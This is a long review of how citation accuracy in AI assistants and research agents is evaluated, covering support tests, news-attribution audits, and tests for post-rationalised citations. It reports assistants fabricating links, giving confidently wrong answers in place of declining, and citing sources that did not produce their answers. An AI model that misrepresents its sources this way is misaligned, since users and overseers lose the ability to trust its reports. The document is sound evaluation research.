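Average recall across the four products is 51.5%, but this figure describes none of them very well. YouChat's recall is far lower than that of the other three, which average 65%.

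The engines with the most accurate citations had the least useful responses, with a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness. Liu and colleagues think copying explains this. A page almost always supports text copied from it, but that text may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its response was not very useful. Engines whose sentences were closer to the cited text also had higher precision (r = 0.80).

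The explanation is plausible, but the correlation comes from four products that differ in many other ways. Their usefulness ratings also differ by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. This evidence isn't enough to conclude that accurate citation makes answers less useful in general.

Gao and colleagues found that citation quality varied greatly with the kind of question. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, five retrieved passages of 100 words for each question. Its citation recall was 73.6% on ambiguous factual questions, 51.1% on questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, and 20.5% on questions that ask for a list, such as the films of a particular actress. Precision was within about a percentage point of recall on all three. GPT-4, with the same number of passages, had lower recall on the first two sets and higher recall on the list questions.

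They also tested a program that returned the top search result as its answer and cited that result as its source. It scored 99.4% on both citation recall and citation precision, but gave only 35.1% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. When it returned only the first two sentences of the result, that share fell to 18.9%. A high citation score is therefore little evidence of a good answer unless the evaluator also measures whether it answers the question.

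### Medical answers

The support test matters in medicine because a reader may act on the answer. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, an automated system that writes medical questions, collects models' answers and checks whether the cited sources support each statement. The study covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, about 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources.

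These shares are of whole responses, so, as in the thousand-claim example, they are higher than the error rates per statement would be. The sample has roughly seven pairs per response. If errors fell at random among seven statements, an error rate of about 9% per statement would make half of the responses fail, and a rate of about 28% would make 90% fail.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) published a later version of the work, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, in *Nature Communications* and again found significant limitations. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 article on health misinformation, notes that in the SourceCheckup results, even models with retrieval gave working links but answers that their sources did not fully support.

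### Long research reports

Newer tests mostly evaluate deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) scores their citations with a measure called FACT. A program pairs each statement in a report with the page it cites, and a language model judges whether the page supports the statement. The two resulting scores are citation accuracy, which is the share of pairs that pass, and "effective citations", which is the average number of passing pairs per report.

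Citation accuracy and the number of effective citations can favour different products. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research averaged 111.21 effective citations per report, by far the most, but both it and OpenAI's agent were notably less accurate than Perplexity's. The number of effective citations increases with the length of the report and doesn't penalise errors. For example, a hypothetical report with 140 citations and 80% accuracy has 112 effective citations and 28 false ones, while a shorter report with 40 citations and 90% accuracy has 36 and 4. The longer report scores about three times as high on effective citations, even though it has seven times as many false ones.

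*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) criticises FACT on similar grounds. Agents can raise their count by citing duplicate or low-quality pages, and an agent may have a low count only because it chose to cite sparingly. Because FACT judges each citation alone, it may also mark a claim as unsupported when the claim combines several sources. In the vitamin D answer, FACT's rule would accept only the two citations for the trial's size and length, giving an accuracy of 33%, compared with 50% under ALCE and 83% under Liu and colleagues' rule. DeepResearch Bench II, a later version of the benchmark, replaced FACT with a measure of whether the report finds the relevant facts.

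The wording of the task also affects these scores. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) tested agents on prompts revised to set stricter requirements for facts and citations. Most agents had lower citation accuracy and fewer effective citations than on the original benchmark, which the paper attributes to the harder task. An accuracy figure from FACT therefore describes an agent's performance on a particular set of prompts.

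*ResearcherBench* (2025) uses a similar pair of measures for questions at the frontier of research. Its faithfulness score is the share of cited claims that their sources support. Its groundedness score is based on how much of the response has citations, so it is closer to a citation rate than to citation recall.

### Working links, relevant pages and supported facts

Onweller and colleagues separate three tests that a single accuracy score would combine. They gave 14 models a total of 130 research questions, some from *DeepResearch Bench*, and used a program to extract each cited sentence and fetch the page. "Link Works" records whether the page opens. "Relevant Content" records whether the first 5,000 characters of the page are on the same topic as the sentence. "Fact Check" records whether the page supports the specific facts, and a citation fails if the facts are contradicted, missing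 or uncertain. A language model makes the last two judgements.

| Model | Link works | Relevant content | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The main result is the difference between the last two columns. A reader who opens a citation from GPT-5.4 will nearly always find a page on the right topic, but by this measure the page supports the facts less than half the time. Skimming the page for relevance would miss most of the failures. An evaluator who checked only links and topics would rate GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 about equally, although their scores on the fact check differ by 29 points.

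Some of the failures may come from the scoring rules. Under Onweller's rule, a citation also covers the uncited sentences before it, so a sentence can fail because it is checked against a source the model didn't cite for it. Under Liu's rule, the same fault would lower recall but not precision. The program also checks each citation separately, as FACT does, so a claim that needs two sources can fail.

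These rules apply to all 14 models, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, though they could explain part of it if the models place their citations differently. The percentages are therefore better for comparing models within the study than for estimating how often a careful reader would find a citation wrong.

### False attribution in news answers

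Journalists have run two large studies of how assistants credit news. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, describes a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for 1,600 queries in all. The task should have been easy, since they chose excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

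When the tools could not identify an article, they generally gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Some tools invented links, and some cited syndicated or copied versions of the article. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee correct citations.

A syndicated copy contains the same words as the original, so it supports the same claims and a reader can check them equally well. Citing it would be right under the AIS test, but the Tow Center lists such citations as a problem because they credit the wrong publisher. The Tow Center's test measures whether a tool can identify a known source, which is harder than finding one that supports the claim. It does not measure how well tools use sources in ordinary answers.

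The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to study how AI assistants answer ordinary news questions. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major errors of accuracy.

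The sourcing figure depends heavily on Gemini. *AI Assistants Misstate Nearly Half of News Summaries, BBC/EBU Audit Finds*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, lists sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, 24% of ChatGPT's, and 15% each for Perplexity and Copilot. These rates average 31.5%, which fits the overall figure, but the average without Gemini is 18%. All of these figures are shares of answers, so they are not directly comparable with a false attribution rate.

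The Tow Center had previously tested ChatGPT alone and found similar problems. The EBU study extended one that the BBC published in February 2025, and beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that results improved somewhat between the two but error levels remained high. EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was seeking ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It is unclear whether either study has been repeated since, so these figures may not describe current assistants.

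### Claims with partial support

The support test is hardest to apply when a source supports only part of a sentence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) gives an example from a system in which several AI agents write a report together. One agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC US was investing $1 billion in AI over three years, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited source did not contain the percentage, which the agent had taken from a LinkedIn post and a PwC article that it had read but did not cite.

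A yes-or-no judgement on the sentence marks this citation as false, just as it would a citation to an unrelated page. Yet the source supports the investment figure, and the agent had evidence for the percentage. The paper classifies the error as "insufficient citations", so a developer knows to make the agent keep track of all its sources.

Splitting sentences into single claims solves part of the problem. The PwC sentence becomes one claim that the source supports and one that it does not. The vitamin D sentence becomes a claim about fractures, which A supports, and a claim about falls, which C and D each support. ALCE and the rule of Liu and colleagues would then agree on all these citations, if the evaluator assigned each citation to the right claim.

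Splitting does not help when a single claim combines sources. Suppose George Harrison's date of birth were on one page and the album's release date on another. Neither page alone would support the claim "He was 25 years old", so an evaluator has to read both together, as Liu and colleagues do. Judging citations separately will underrate any assistant that is good at combining evidence. That is a serious flaw in a test of research reports, because much of the work of writing them is combining evidence.

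### True claims with an unsupportive source

The eye-study citation in Jeong's vaccine example fails the support test, even though the efficacy figure was about right. Someone who only wanted the figure might object that the answer gave them what they needed. Supporters of the test can reply that this person was lucky, since a wrong figure with an equally irrelevant citation would have looked no different to them.

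Gao and colleagues' results show that ranking methods by their citations can favor the one that gives fewer of the expected claims. On the Reddit questions, ChatGPT covered 18.6% of the expected claims when it answered from memory and 12.0% when it worked from retrieved passages. But its citation recall from memory was only 15.5%, even after a program searched for matching passages, compared with 51.1% when it worked from retrieved passages.

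Whether that is the right choice depends on whether anyone uses the citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked 26 researchers to edit text written by a language model, once with ordinary source citations and once with an interface that matched each claim to its evidence and marked unsupported claims. Participants trusted the model less with the detailed interface but relied on its text just as much. Limited time and a cluttered display, among other factors, could explain this, and the sample was small. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that readers will act on better citations.

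This weakens the argument from readers' needs, but the support test is still useful. An editor, a fact-checker or an automated filter can use citations to check an answer before it reaches the reader, and none of them could check the vaccine figure against the eye study.

### False claims with a supporting source

The support test can also give a perfect score to a false answer. Suppose the assistant writes that vitamin D supplements halve the risk of fractures and cites a supplement seller's page that says so. If the claim is false, the answer still has a recall and precision of 100% and a false attribution rate of zero. This happens because Rashkin and colleagues chose to treat the source as a reference work. That is reasonable for a fixed collection that someone has vetted, but much less so for the open web. Seo and colleagues found that assistants often cite types of source unsuited to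 the subject there.

Attributing the claim to its source can fix some of these answers. "The seller claims that its supplements halve the risk" accurately describes the page and shows the reader where the claim comes from. A support test doesn't measure this improvement, because the answer passes with or without the attribution.

The other remedy is to score the source separately. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. For medical claims, adequacy depends on the study's design, date and population, and on the authority of the institution behind it. Evaluators will probably disagree more about adequacy than about support, because a page that is adequate for general reading may not be adequate for choosing a treatment.

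That disagreement is a good reason to score adequacy separately from support. Separate scores also show whether a fault lies in the writing stage, as when an assistant misreports a clinical trial, or in the search stage, as when it accurately repeats a seller's page.

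## The view that the cited source must have produced the answer

A cited source can support a claim without having produced it, because a model may answer from memory and then attach a retrieved passage that happens to agree. Some evaluators count this as a fault because they read a citation as a statement of where the answer came from.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the assistant retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally influenced the claim. Citation precision measures only whether the document supports the claim. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then searches the documents for something to cite.

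The paper's example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model answers "Berlin", and the retrieved documents include one that names Berlin as the capital and one that praises its nightlife. If the model took its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If it answered from memory and cites the first document, the citation is correct but post-rationalised. If it answered from memory and cites the second because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is post-rationalised and wrong.

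An evaluator cannot tell a faithful citation from a correct but post-rationalised one by reading the answer and its source. The false attribution rate, as defined here, counts both as correct.

If an assistant writes its answer first and searches for sources afterwards, the cited document cannot have influenced the answer, and Wallat and colleagues regard all such citations as unfaithful. When an assistant retrieves documents first and writes the citations along with the answer, it is harder to tell whether a cited document influenced the answer. Evaluators study these cases by changing the retrieved passages and running the model again.

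### Removing a passage

The simplest test is to delete the cited passage from the model's input and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the passage probably influenced it.

*ProvenAI* does this for every retrieved passage, cited or not, and gives each one an influence score:

φ = 0.8a + 0.2c

Here a is how much the answer's wording changes when the passage is missing, from 0 (the same set of words) to 1 (no words in common), and c is how much the set of citations changes, on the same scale. A cited passage is "used" if it scores above a threshold and a "hallucinated citation" if it scores below it, even though the source exists. An uncited passage is "uncited influential" above the threshold and "low influence" below it.

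In one example from the paper, the model had to say whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly identified both as American and cited the two right documents out of ten. When the researchers removed each document in turn, only one of the two cited documents counted as used, while seven of the eight uncited documents counted as influential. The paper suggests that passages about other American film-makers may have reinforced the answer.

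The evidence is weaker than the labels suggest. The researchers turned off document removal in their main run of 7,405 questions because it would have required about 11 model runs per question, so the comparison of cited and influential documents rests on this one example. The threshold is usually the median score of the ten documents, so about half count as influential however large or small the effects are. The mean score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the cited document labelled as weak must have scored about 0.65 or more. Nearly every removal changed most of the words in the answer, and a score based on shared words cannot distinguish a different answer from a rephrasing of the same one.

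An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. If the model has memorised that Berlin is Germany's capital and a passage contains the same fact, removing the passage won't change the answer, even if the model had used it. The same happens when two passages contain the same fact. Removing passages therefore works worst as a test on well-known facts, because the model is most likely to have memorised them.

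Abbas and colleagues checked removal against labels from an alteration test. They measured how well each method ranked claims from memory above claims from the passages, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on six models. Their explanation is that removal measures how much a passage contributes to the likelihood of a claim, which can be small even when the claim came from that passage.

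### Altering a fact in the passages

In their alteration test, Abbas and colleagues take a value from the model's original answer, usually a date, and replace it with a false one in the passages, so that the passages differ from the model's memory. They count a claim as coming from the passages if the model now gives the false value, and from memory if it repeats the original. They discard the 19% to 24% of records where it gives neither.

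In one case, the model was asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, and the altered passages dated the film to 1952. The model still wrote 1977 and cited three passages. In another, it followed the altered passages and dated the first iPhone to 1967. The iPhone answer is wrong, but it counts as faithful because the model took it from the source it cited.

On a set of ambiguous factual questions, the share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share, 15.7%. Larger models presumably remember more facts, but a Qwen model of similar size to Llama had a share of only 8.2%, which suggests that training matters at least as much as size.

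These rates depend heavily on how far the researchers moved the date.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting a date that is 150 years off is reasonable, and a model that does so may well have read the passage carefully. Abbas and colleagues accept this and describe their measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. They consider the smallest change, two to five years, the closest approximation to provenance because the altered date is still believable. The 4.6% and 8.5% rates are therefore better estimates than the headline rates.

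Even a small change to the passages creates a conflict with the model's memory that the originals did not contain. A model might normally read the date in the passage and fall back on memory only when the passage looks wrong. A model that follows the altered passage might also have relied on memory when the two agreed. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right value without any passages for 220 of its claims, yet it followed the altered passages on 191 of them. Altering the passages shows which source the model follows when passage and memory disagree, and an evaluator has to assume that it used the same source when they agreed.

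Some answers draw on both the passage and the model's memory. When asked about the last season of *Jersey Shore*, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and could be an error. Its answers included similar warnings in 140 cases, about a quarter of its records. The researchers count these answers as coming from the passages, and leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. When people labelled a sample of the same model's answers, their majority disagreed with the program in 20 cases and attributed 18 of those to memory.

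The test also requires the evaluator to change every copy of the fact. In an earlier version, the researchers changed the passages' text but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model that read 2016 in the title would appear to have remembered it. Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The test is hard to run when the evaluator cannot control all the text an assistant reads, as with a commercial product that searches the live web.

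It also misses many claims, because it only works when a number appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of answers to the ambiguous factual questions had such a number, compared with 16.5% of answers to questions from Reddit. The rates provide little evidence about explanations and arguments, where it is harder even to define what it means for one passage to have produced the claim.

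Abbas and colleagues also argue that support checks cannot detect post-rationalisation, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This is true by definition for the original passages, but their experiment is weaker evidence for it than they suggest. The altered passages contradicted the claims from memory, so a good support check should have caught those claims. The programs they tried did about as well as chance, mostly because they were poor at detecting a changed date.

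### Planting words in a passage

In a planting test of how a model chooses its citations, Wallat and colleagues first had the model answer a question with citations. They then added a short phrase from the answer to a passage that did not support the claim, and ran the question again to see whether the model would cite that passage for the phrase.

For example, researchers asked a model who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and it answered "Carl Weathers" with two citations. They then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage from Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer but cited the address as a third source.

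Cohere trained the model, Command R+, specifically to answer from documents. The model cited the doctored passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated question, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages exclude cases where the phrase did not reappear in the new answer. The researchers doctored 702 relevant but previously uncited passages, and the phrase reappeared in 476 cases. The model cited the passage in 273 of those, which is 57% of the 476 but 39% of the 702.

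Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They planted four consecutive words from the model's own answer in passages, and added a control that used the same passages without the planted words. The results below are for Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

| Passage with the planted words | Cited with the words | Cited without them |
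|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited for the claim | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | 0 of 371 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 40 of 371 (10.8%) | 0 of 371 |
| Already cited for another sentence | 58 of 69 (84.1%) | 69 of 69 |

The zero in the first row follows from the design. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and because the model ran without randomness, it gives its original answer again. The researchers had chosen the passage because that answer did not cite it for the claim. The control confirms that the planted words caused all 52 citations, but it adds no independent evidence about the model. The zero in the second row is more informative because the researchers had also swapped one passage for another there, and the swap alone could have led to citations.

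The raw rate in the last row is a misleading measure of post-rationalisation. Across four question sets, the model cited these passages 79% to 90% of the time, but the researchers had selected passages that the answer already cited, and they accepted a citation anywhere in the new answer. Without the planted words the rate was 100%, so planting lowered it. When they counted only citations attached to the right claim, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. This artefact does not explain the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for similar passages, because they checked whether the citation was attached to the planted phrase.

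The citation format may explain some of the difference between 57% and 14% for relevant but uncited passages. Command R+ could attach several sources to a phrase, so it could cite the doctored passage alongside the original ones. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so a model could cite the doctored passage only in place of the original. The models also differed, and Khan and Bhuyan kept cases where the phrase did not reappear. The questions also affect the rate, which was only 2.9% for the same Qwen model on a set of questions answered from web pages.

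They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model by rewarding correct answers. None of the agents improved measurably on the original model, though the experiment would probably have detected a difference of about seven percentage points. One was 3.0 points worse on the web-page questions. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since the reward did not depend on whether the citations were right. But all the models worked from fixed passages, so the result may not apply when the agents do their own searching.

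Planting words in a document cannot show that an answer came from memory. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer and cited the cartoon summary. It could have read the answer in the Ledger article both times and matched words only when choosing the citation, so the original citation might have been faithful. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions, but they measured how often a citation moves when they plant words to attract it.

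Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable explanation. Their prompt told the model to use only the numbered passages, and the doctored passage contained words from the claim after planting, so the model may have cited it in a clumsy attempt to follow the instruction. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

### Looking inside the model

Some researchers look for the origin of an answer in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether an answer came from the passage or from memory.

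To train the probe, they needed examples where they already knew whether the answer came from the passage or the model's memory. They took names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could supply each name without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to complete a sentence about it from memory. If it could not, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. This gave them about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

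The best probes scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A simpler probe was right 94% to 99% of the time on two other question sets without retraining. A classifier given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording helped predict some of the answers but not enough to explain the probes' success.

In all these examples the model had only one usable source. When it has two, as in the Berlin case, the source of the answer is in doubt and the probe is much harder to check. When both memory and the passage contained the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage, but the researchers could not independently verify this. They also tested questions the model could answer from memory, with the correct answer planted in an unrelated passage. The probe's score fell to 0.724, which suggests that it partly detects whether the passage contains the answer, whether or not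 the model used it. Each model also needs its own probe, and training one requires access to the model's activations, which outside evaluators don't have for most commercial assistants.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied activations from one run into the other to see which of them switched the citation on or off. When the question was "What is the capital of Uganda?", copying the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to do this, although the question was the same in both runs. The model therefore seems to cite a document partly because a name in it matches a name in the question.

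The activation at the answer was not among the most important for the citation. Amplifying the parts of the model that promoted citing recovered more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed the answers. Both results suggest that partly separate processes determine what the model answers and whether it cites a source, as post-rationalisation would require.

The experiment covers one small model and mostly short questions about single facts. The irrelevant documents were sentences of the same form about other subjects, so the model could reliably pick out the relevant document by matching names. A document about Uganda that does not name its capital would better test whether the model cites a document only because the name matches.

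### Whether readers need the causal history

The main objection to this view comes from proponents of the support test, who hold that readers can check a claim without knowing how the model arrived at it. A cited document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany is equally good evidence whether the model read it before answering or found it afterwards. People also write sentences from memory and look up the reference later, and nobody considers the reference false for that reason.

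This objection seems right for readers who open the source and understand it, but many readers do neither and judge an answer by the reputation of the sources it cites. Wallat and colleagues argue that faithful citations would justify this, because the answer would depend on those sources. Suppose an assistant gives a drug dose that it learned from a forum post and cites a national guideline that happens to agree. The dose is right, but the reader trusts the assistant's method more than they should.

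The difference matters when the assistant's memory and the source disagree. If the guideline changes, an assistant that answers from memory may give the old dose and cite the new guideline. A support check could then catch the error, but every earlier check would have passed and given no warning. Altering the guideline in a test could reveal the problem in advance. The test cannot prove where an ordinary answer came from, but that matters less here because the evaluator wants to know what the assistant will do when its memory and the source disagree.

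Boer and colleagues provide some evidence that relying on the wrong source leads to errors. When a model had to use the passage, answering from memory raised the error rate by about 30%. When the passage was irrelevant and the model had to use its memory, relying on the passage raised the error rate by up to 70%. They used a probe to identify which source the model had used, so the probe's mistakes affect these figures.

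The larger increase came from trusting a passage, so an evaluator should not simply reward models for following their sources, because that would favour the model that dated the iPhone to 1967. Wallat and colleagues propose that a model may answer from memory but should then leave the claim uncited or name "model memory" as its source. An assistant that did this would tell readers more accurately where its claims came from, but it would have a lower citation rate and lower citation recall than one that attached a matching passage to every sentence.

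## Whether to score the model alone or the whole system

The tests that alter a passage or read a model's activations mostly examine the model alone, but users receive the output of a whole system, including its search tool and any gate. An evaluator can report raw accuracy, full-pipeline accuracy or both. The gap between the two depends heavily on how the evaluator defines "raw".

### Three meanings of "raw" accuracy

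The *memory score* is the share of questions the model answers correctly without retrieval. It measures what the model learned in training.

The *draft score* is the share it answers correctly with its search results in hand, before any gate has run.

The *citation-blind score* is the share of delivered answers that are correct when the evaluator ignores the citations. It can differ from the raw score, which grades the model's draft, because the system's checks run before the answer is delivered. Many tests have no such checks, so the draft is the delivered answer and the two scores are the same.

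All three differ from full-pipeline accuracy, which requires the delivered answer to be correct and correctly sourced. How much they differ depends on how often each stage of the system fails.

### How losses multiply

Suppose an assistant finds the right document for 90% of questions. When it has the right document, it reads it correctly 90% of the time. When it has read it correctly, it cites it correctly 85% of the time, and the gate passes 90% of the answers that are right in every respect. Then:

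Full-pipeline accuracy = 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.62

Of 1,000 questions, 900 get through retrieval without an error, 810 are still free of errors after reading, about 689 after citing, and about 620 when the answer reaches the user. Each stage fails on at most 15% of the questions it receives, but the user gets a correct and correctly sourced answer to fewer than two-thirds of the original questions.

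The multiplication is valid only if the evaluator measured each rate on the questions that had passed every earlier stage. Developers often test a search tool on one set of questions and a model on another. Multiplying those rates assumes that failures at different stages are independent, which is doubtful because an obscure topic probably makes both searching and reading harder. If the four rates came from separate measurements on all 1,000 questions, full-pipeline accuracy could be as high as 85% if the failures all fell on the same questions, or as low as 55% if no question failed twice.

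The formula also treats every early failure as final, but a model may answer correctly from memory when its search fails. Suppose it does so for 30 of the 100 questions where retrieval failed. Then 840 drafts have the right answer, but only 689 of them cite the correct source. The other 151 cite a wrong source, and the remaining 160 drafts have the wrong answer.

Suppose also that the gate lets through 20% of the 311 faulty drafts. The user then sees 620 good answers, 30 right answers with a wrong source and 32 wrong answers. If the same model can answer 550 of the questions from memory alone, the three raw scores compare with full-pipeline accuracy as follows.

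| Meaning of "raw" | Raw score | Full-pipeline accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory score | 55% | 62% | −7 points |
| Draft score | 84% | 62% | 22 points |
| Citation-blind score | 65% | 62% | 3 points |

A vendor could use the memory score to argue that its system improves on the model, while a critic could use the draft score to argue that the same system loses a quarter of the model's right answers.

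Whether the gate looks good or bad depends on the denominator. Without it, 68.9% of the 1,000 questions would get a correct and correctly sourced answer. With it, only 62.0% do, because it withholds 69 good answers. But the assistant now delivers only 682 answers, and 620 of them, or 91%, are good. The gate has lowered full-pipeline accuracy by 7 points and raised the accuracy of the answers users see by 22. Full-pipeline accuracy counts a withheld answer as wrong, so it should be reported with the share of questions the assistant declined.

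### Right answers with the wrong evidence

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, measured the gap between right answers and correctly sourced ones in 20 models. Their test has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, averaging about 41 pages each. The model sees the pages and must both answer the question and give the coordinates of a box around each paragraph, table or figure it relies on. To decide which evidence an answer needs, the researchers hid one element at a time from a strong model and labelled the element crucial if that model could no longer answer.

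A language model then graded each answer from 0 to 5 for correctness, and graded the evidence on the same scale. The joint score, called Strict Attributed Accuracy, is the share of questions that meet two conditions:

- the answer has a grade of at least 4
- the evidence has a grade of at least 4, or the model's boxes match at least 60% of the crucial elements

A box matches an element if their overlap covers at least half of the total area that the two cover together.

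Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best joint score, 76.0. GPT-5.4 had the highest answer score, 87.1, but a joint score of only 59.0. In one case, a user asked what two kinds of contractor would charge per hour if a contract ran for all its optional extra years. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly but drew its box around a different price table, where the first rate was $145 instead of $170. Someone checking against that table would have concluded that the answer was wrong.

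The scores of 87.1 and 59.0 can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The joint score of 59.0 is a percentage of questions, while 87.1 is an average grade of about 4.36 out of 5, converted to a 100-point scale. If the grades are whole numbers, an average of 4.36 is possible with anything from 68% to 100% of answers reaching the pass mark of 4. The published scores therefore show only that between 13% and 41% of GPT-5.4's right answers lacked adequate evidence.

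In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) tested six open models on 719 of the questions, all about single documents. Between 82% and 97% of the models' right answers failed the joint score.

They then changed how the models pointed to their evidence. Each model quoted the relevant text instead of giving coordinates, one program divided the pages into blocks, and another matched each quote to the most similar block. The questions, pages and models stayed the same. The results for four of the models were:

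| Model | Joint score with boxes | Joint score with quotes | Right answers that fail, boxes | Right answers that fail, quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.1% | 51.5% | 82.1% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9.2% | 42.4% | 87.1% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.0% | 29.6% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.4% | 22.4% | 97.0% | 41.2% |

The average answer grade moved by less than 2.5 points for five of the six models, so the large gains came almost entirely from the evidence. This makes it hard to say what a model's citation accuracy "alone" would be. The test with boxes partly measures how well a model writes coordinates, a skill a product may not need.

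Ma and colleagues had considered this objection and found that imprecise boxes accounted for only 1% to 5% of failures, while 35% to 52% involved the wrong page or the wrong element. The two findings are compatible because a model that is bad at writing coordinates can put its box on another paragraph, which would count as choosing the wrong element.

The gains also don't come from the models alone. When Liu, Zhang and Xiao gave the matching program only the user's question, with no quote from the model, it still found 23% to 29% of the necessary evidence, compared with 25% to 45% when it had the quotes. The program also returns a block for every quote, even an invented one, so it can turn a fabrication into a plausible citation. A score for the whole system would count that citation as a success if the block was relevant.

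Image size can also affect scores. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels per page for one open model, its answer score fell from 72.3 to 66.8, but its joint score fell by nearly half, from 22.5 to 11.8. They had given Gemini the original PDFs and most open models shrunken pages, and they acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

### The case for scoring what the user receives

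Scoring the whole system measures the answer that users see. A false citation doesn't mislead them if a filter removes it first, and they can still get a poor answer from a good model if the search tool returns poor pages. Outside evaluators also have a practical reason to score the whole system, because most commercial products don't show the model's drafts.

Some vendors of legal research tools had promised citations free of hallucinations because their tools retrieved real legal documents. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), an early study from Stanford University, tested the finished products with legal questions. It counted a response as hallucinated if the response was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. The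 products have changed since, so these rates describe the versions tested. The comparison with GPT-4 is also an imperfect measure of what retrieval adds, because a product may run on a different model. Still, the result was a good reason to test a product instead of inferring its accuracy from its design.

More recently, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten systems gave in answer to research questions. They classed a link as fabricated if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. A real page that has gone offline is therefore counted as fabricated if the archive never saved it. All ten systems could search the web, but between 3% and 13% of their links were fabricated, depending on the system.

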